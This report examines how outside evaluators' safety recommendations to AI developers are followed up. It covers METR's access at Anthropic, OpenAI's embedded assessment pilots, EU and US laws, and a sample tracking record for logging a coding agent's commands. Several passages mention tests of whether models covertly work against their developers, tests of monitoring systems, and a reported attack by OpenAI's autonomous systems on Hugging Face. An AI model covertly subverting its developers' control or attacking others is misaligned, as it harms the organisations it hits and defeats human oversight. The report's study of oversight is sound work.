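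The trial would also leave ten recommendations unchecked, so it should not include any whose neglect could be catastrophic. The company might also become more careful about all 20 once it knew it was being checked, which would hide part of the effect. Olken had the same worry about neighbouring villages, so he assigned audits to whole subdistricts. There are only a handful of AI companies, and they watch one another closely, so the checks may affect every possible comparison group.

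## Follow-up under current AI laws and access agreements

As of December 2026, outside evaluators who make recommendations to an AI developer usually have no right to an answer. Their access agreements mainly cover what they may see and publish, and the main AI laws concern developers' own safety plans. By contrast, large online platforms in the European Union (EU) must carry out their auditors' recommendations or explain why they haven't.

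### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full commitment, under which the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

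*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can describe these redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified.

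Two METR reports published in the following three weeks had weaker terms. The first reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Jurkovic and colleagues said they had taken on that work before the October announcement and expected different terms in future. For the second, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

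Anyone who tracks Anthropic's answers to METR has to check which terms applied to each report. A report may leave out an old recommendation because METR had nothing to add or because Anthropic removed the passage. Removal is more likely where the terms give Anthropic broad powers to cut material.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. As evidence of closeness, Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR takes no money from AI companies, but friendships can also make a reviewer lenient.

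The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the regulator can order changes. Gyges wrote the criticism a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The lack of a veto addresses part of it, but METR still can't make Anthropic do anything.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

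A year earlier, OpenAI's sample contracts for outside assessors required the company's approval for their publications and made the contract terms confidential, according to excerpts OpenAI published. An assessor who signed such a contract could not freely explain the limits it had worked under. The agreements of November 2026 are more open in this respect.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Transluce is a non-profit research lab. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

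| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Length | Described as ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company may keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
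| What the evaluator may tell the public | What kind of information is missing, and whether removing it was justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the deal. Apollo will send six people and publish two reports.

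Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the other two organisations, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

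Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI's engineers may well act on Goodfire's advice faster than on anyone else's, since the advice is mainly for them. But outsiders will probably see little of the advice or of what OpenAI did with it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted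 findings, so a body with authority over the company can compare them with the public report.

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI declined. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a promised safeguard had never been switched on, Apollo could follow this up, but it would need to find the setting itself or get OpenAI to formally confirm the engineer's account before publishing it.

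OpenAI also wants time to act before the public hears about a problem. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, which *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports include time to fix findings before publication. The November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes follow-up harder. A company that fixes half of a problem during the delay may persuade the assessor to describe only the other half, and readers would never learn what the original recommendation was. The assessor could avoid this by dating its first list of recommendations and publishing it after the delay.

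### Replies and return visits

Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to answer recommendations or provide for a visit to check what OpenAI did about them. Neither provision appears in the terms Mowshowitz quotes for the other three organisations, or in those Сизов reports for METR at Anthropic. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI voluntarily explained why it had rejected some of the recommendations.

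Transluce's plan with OpenAI comes closest to a return check. The two intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, although they haven't settled the details. Transluce could then check whether OpenAI had acted on the pilot's findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes another exercise that could support follow-up. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is releasing anything. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so they could have kept an embarrassing comparison with the previous round out of the public version.

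Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Keeping a similar public list of recommendations and OpenAI's responses would take little extra work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, and its work at OpenAI covers four such claims. One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. An evaluator could also test a company's claim that it has carried out last year's recommendation, if the company agreed to add that claim to the list.

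### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the promise followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. On this view, evaluators need something close to an employee's access so that they can see training and internal use.

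Many safety researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

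Two of the four organisations have described their access as limited. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo Research accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that OpenAI had confined the work to part of one model's training. According to the same report, Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

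OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the industry had no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

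OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and according to Mowshowitz its announcement does not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic, which also signed the accord, describes it as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Four agreements with outside organisations plausibly satisfy that commitment, as Mowshowitz accepts, but they don't provide what Altman promised.

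The hypothetical company with the coding agent did something similar when it replaced the evaluator's 90 days of storage with its own 30 days and reported success. A tracker should list the accord and the pledge as separate commitments. In December 2026, a fair grade for the pledge would be "partly implemented", since OpenAI has let evaluators in but has not given them the access Altman described. The larger assessment that Transluce hopes to begin in early 2027 will be a good test of whether OpenAI meant the first phase as a step towards that access. Mowshowitz hopes it did, and he credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators when it didn't have to choose any.

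### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models. The main exceptions are when a model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, and when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Signatories must also give the Commission any available reports from the evaluators, but the code doesn't require them to answer each recommendation in those reports.

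The European Commission has much stronger powers than an evaluator. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can tell a company to reduce a risk and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company offers to make changes, the Commission can make the offer binding. An evaluator's recommendation could gain legal force if the Commission took it up, but the evaluator can't make the Commission do so.

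California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company uses outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new model, it must report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting almost no involvement, and the law doesn't require it to respond to the evaluators' recommendations.

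SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose the company with the coding agent writes into its framework that staff read every flagged command within one day. If staff read the commands only once a week and the company publicly says it is following the framework, it may be breaking the law. An evaluator could therefore ask a company to add an accepted recommendation to its framework. The company's lawyers would have reason to prefer a promise in a private letter, which carries less risk.

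The law also lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the removal was justified.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Like SB 53, it focuses on developers' own frameworks and on incidents, and does not require them to follow an evaluator's advice.

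### The rule for large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks it creates for society, and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable for making them.

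The platform then has one month to adopt an *audit implementation report*, which sets out how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, the report must explain why and describe anything the platform has done instead to correct the breach. The platform must publish the audit and this report together, normally within three months of receiving the audit.

This gives the public the auditor's own wording and a reply to each item by a fixed date, both of which are missing from most AI reviews. However, the platform writes the implementation report itself, and after one month the report will contain mostly plans. Readers have to wait for the next yearly audit to find out whether the platform carried them out.

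The platform also chooses its auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the trial there. The Digital Services Act limits this conflict of interest. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit during the previous year, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. But nobody assigns auditors at random or routinely repeats a sample of their tests.

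Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and many of the largest received negative opinions. Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion about any single duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that failed on one minor point would get the same result as one that failed on twenty serious ones. The opinion is therefore a poor measure of progress from year to year. To measure progress, a reader has to compare the individual recommendations with the next year's findings.

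The audits' effect on platforms is also hard to measure. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly over its advertising database and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The fine followed the Commission's own investigation, so it shows that the Commission enforces the law but is little evidence of whether platforms follow their auditors' advice. Platforms may also carry out a recommendation because they fear the Commission, which can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. An evaluator could include the one-month reply requirement in an access agreement without any new law, but could not impose such a fine.

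### A tracking record for one recommendation

The recommendation about the coding agent can show what a good public record would contain. In January, before the company replies, the evaluator fills in all of the first table except the line for the reply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | Log every command the coding agent runs on company servers, keep the logs for 90 days, and have a staff member read flagged commands within one day |
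| Risk | High: the agent could damage or copy important systems, and nobody could reconstruct what it had done |
| Applies to | Any AI agent that can run commands on these servers, whatever model it uses |
| Deadline | 31 October |
| Company's reply (February) | Agrees to log the commands, keep the logs for 30 days and read flagged commands "promptly" |

The evaluator checks the company's work at the end of September and enters the results for each part separately.

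| | Log every command | Keep logs for 90 days | Read flagged commands within one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's status | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |
| Outside status | Implemented | Declined; the company keeps them for 30 days | Partly implemented |
| Evidence seen | Logs from ten days that the evaluator picked, and 20 test commands, all of which appeared in the logs | The oldest log was 30 days old | Reading times for 40 flagged commands that the evaluator picked; staff had read six within a day |
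| Reason for refusal | None | Cost of storage | Cost of staff |
| Date of recheck | 15 November | 15 November | 15 November |

The company grades itself against its own February wording, while the evaluator uses the original. When the two assessments appear together, readers can see that the company and the evaluator agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the company was obliged to do.

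A log can look complete and still leave things out, so the evaluator had the agent run 20 harmless commands at times the company didn't know, then searched the log for them. The evaluator also found that six of 40 flagged commands (15%) were read within a day. If someone reads the whole queue once a week and flagged commands arrive evenly, about one in seven (14%) will wait less than a day, so the company is probably still reading them weekly.

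Suppose the company says the number of flagged commands and the reading times are confidential because they would help an attacker. The evaluator keeps the grade but changes the public entry on evidence to: "The evidence is reading times for a sample the evaluator picked. The figures are withheld at the company's request, and the grade depends on them." The evaluator also states whether it thinks the request was reasonable, as METR can at Anthropic, and sends the full figures to a committee of the company's board, as Transluce will at OpenAI.

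The evaluator can also publish a *hash* of the confidential file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone who later gets access to the file can recalculate the code, and if it differs, somebody has changed the file. This stops either side from quietly replacing the figures, but it doesn't show that the original figures were right.

If an employee tells the evaluator about the weekly reading but the company refuses to confirm it or show the reading times, the outside status should be "not enough information", with a note that the company declined to provide evidence. Recording the part as "not implemented" would rely on a claim that nobody outside the company could check, and accepting the company's status would reward it for withholding evidence.

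On 1 October, a month before the deadline, the company replaces the model behind the agent with a newer one. It asks the evaluator to close the recommendation because the agent the evaluator tested no longer exists. The recommendation stays open with its original deadline because the "Applies to" line covers the new agent, which can run commands on the same servers. Otherwise, a company that releases a new model every few months could let every recommendation expire.

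Only some of the September evidence still holds after the change. The storage system is the same, so the finding about 30 days stands. But the new agent may run commands by a route that the logs don't cover, so the outside status for the first part changes from "implemented" to "implemented for the old model, new model not checked". The automatic filter may also miss dangerous commands that the old model never used. The evaluator therefore repeats the 20 test commands with the new agent on 15 November and includes some that the filter should flag.

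If the company had instead removed every AI agent from its servers, the evaluator could close the recommendation as no longer applicable, note which parts were never carried out, and reopen it if another agent were added.

The recheck also depends on the evaluator still having access in November, which it would not have under a six-week agreement that began in September. In that case, the entry should read "recheck due 15 November, evaluator no longer has access", and the recommendation should stay open until the company gives someone access to do the recheck.
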